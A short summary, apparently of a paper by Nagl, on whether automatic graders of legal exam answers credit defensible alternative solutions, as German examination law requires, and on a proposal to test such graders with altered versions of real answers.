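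Lawyers can reach opposite conclusions and both be right. German examination law forbids examiners to mark a well-argued, defensible solution as wrong, but a rubric based on one model answer may do so. Nagl found no study testing whether automatic graders of legal answers credit such alternatives. He proposes testing each grader on altered versions of real answers before anyone relies on it. Removing a decisive reason should lower the score, adding an invented authority should not raise it, and replacing the expected solution with another defensible one should not lower it.
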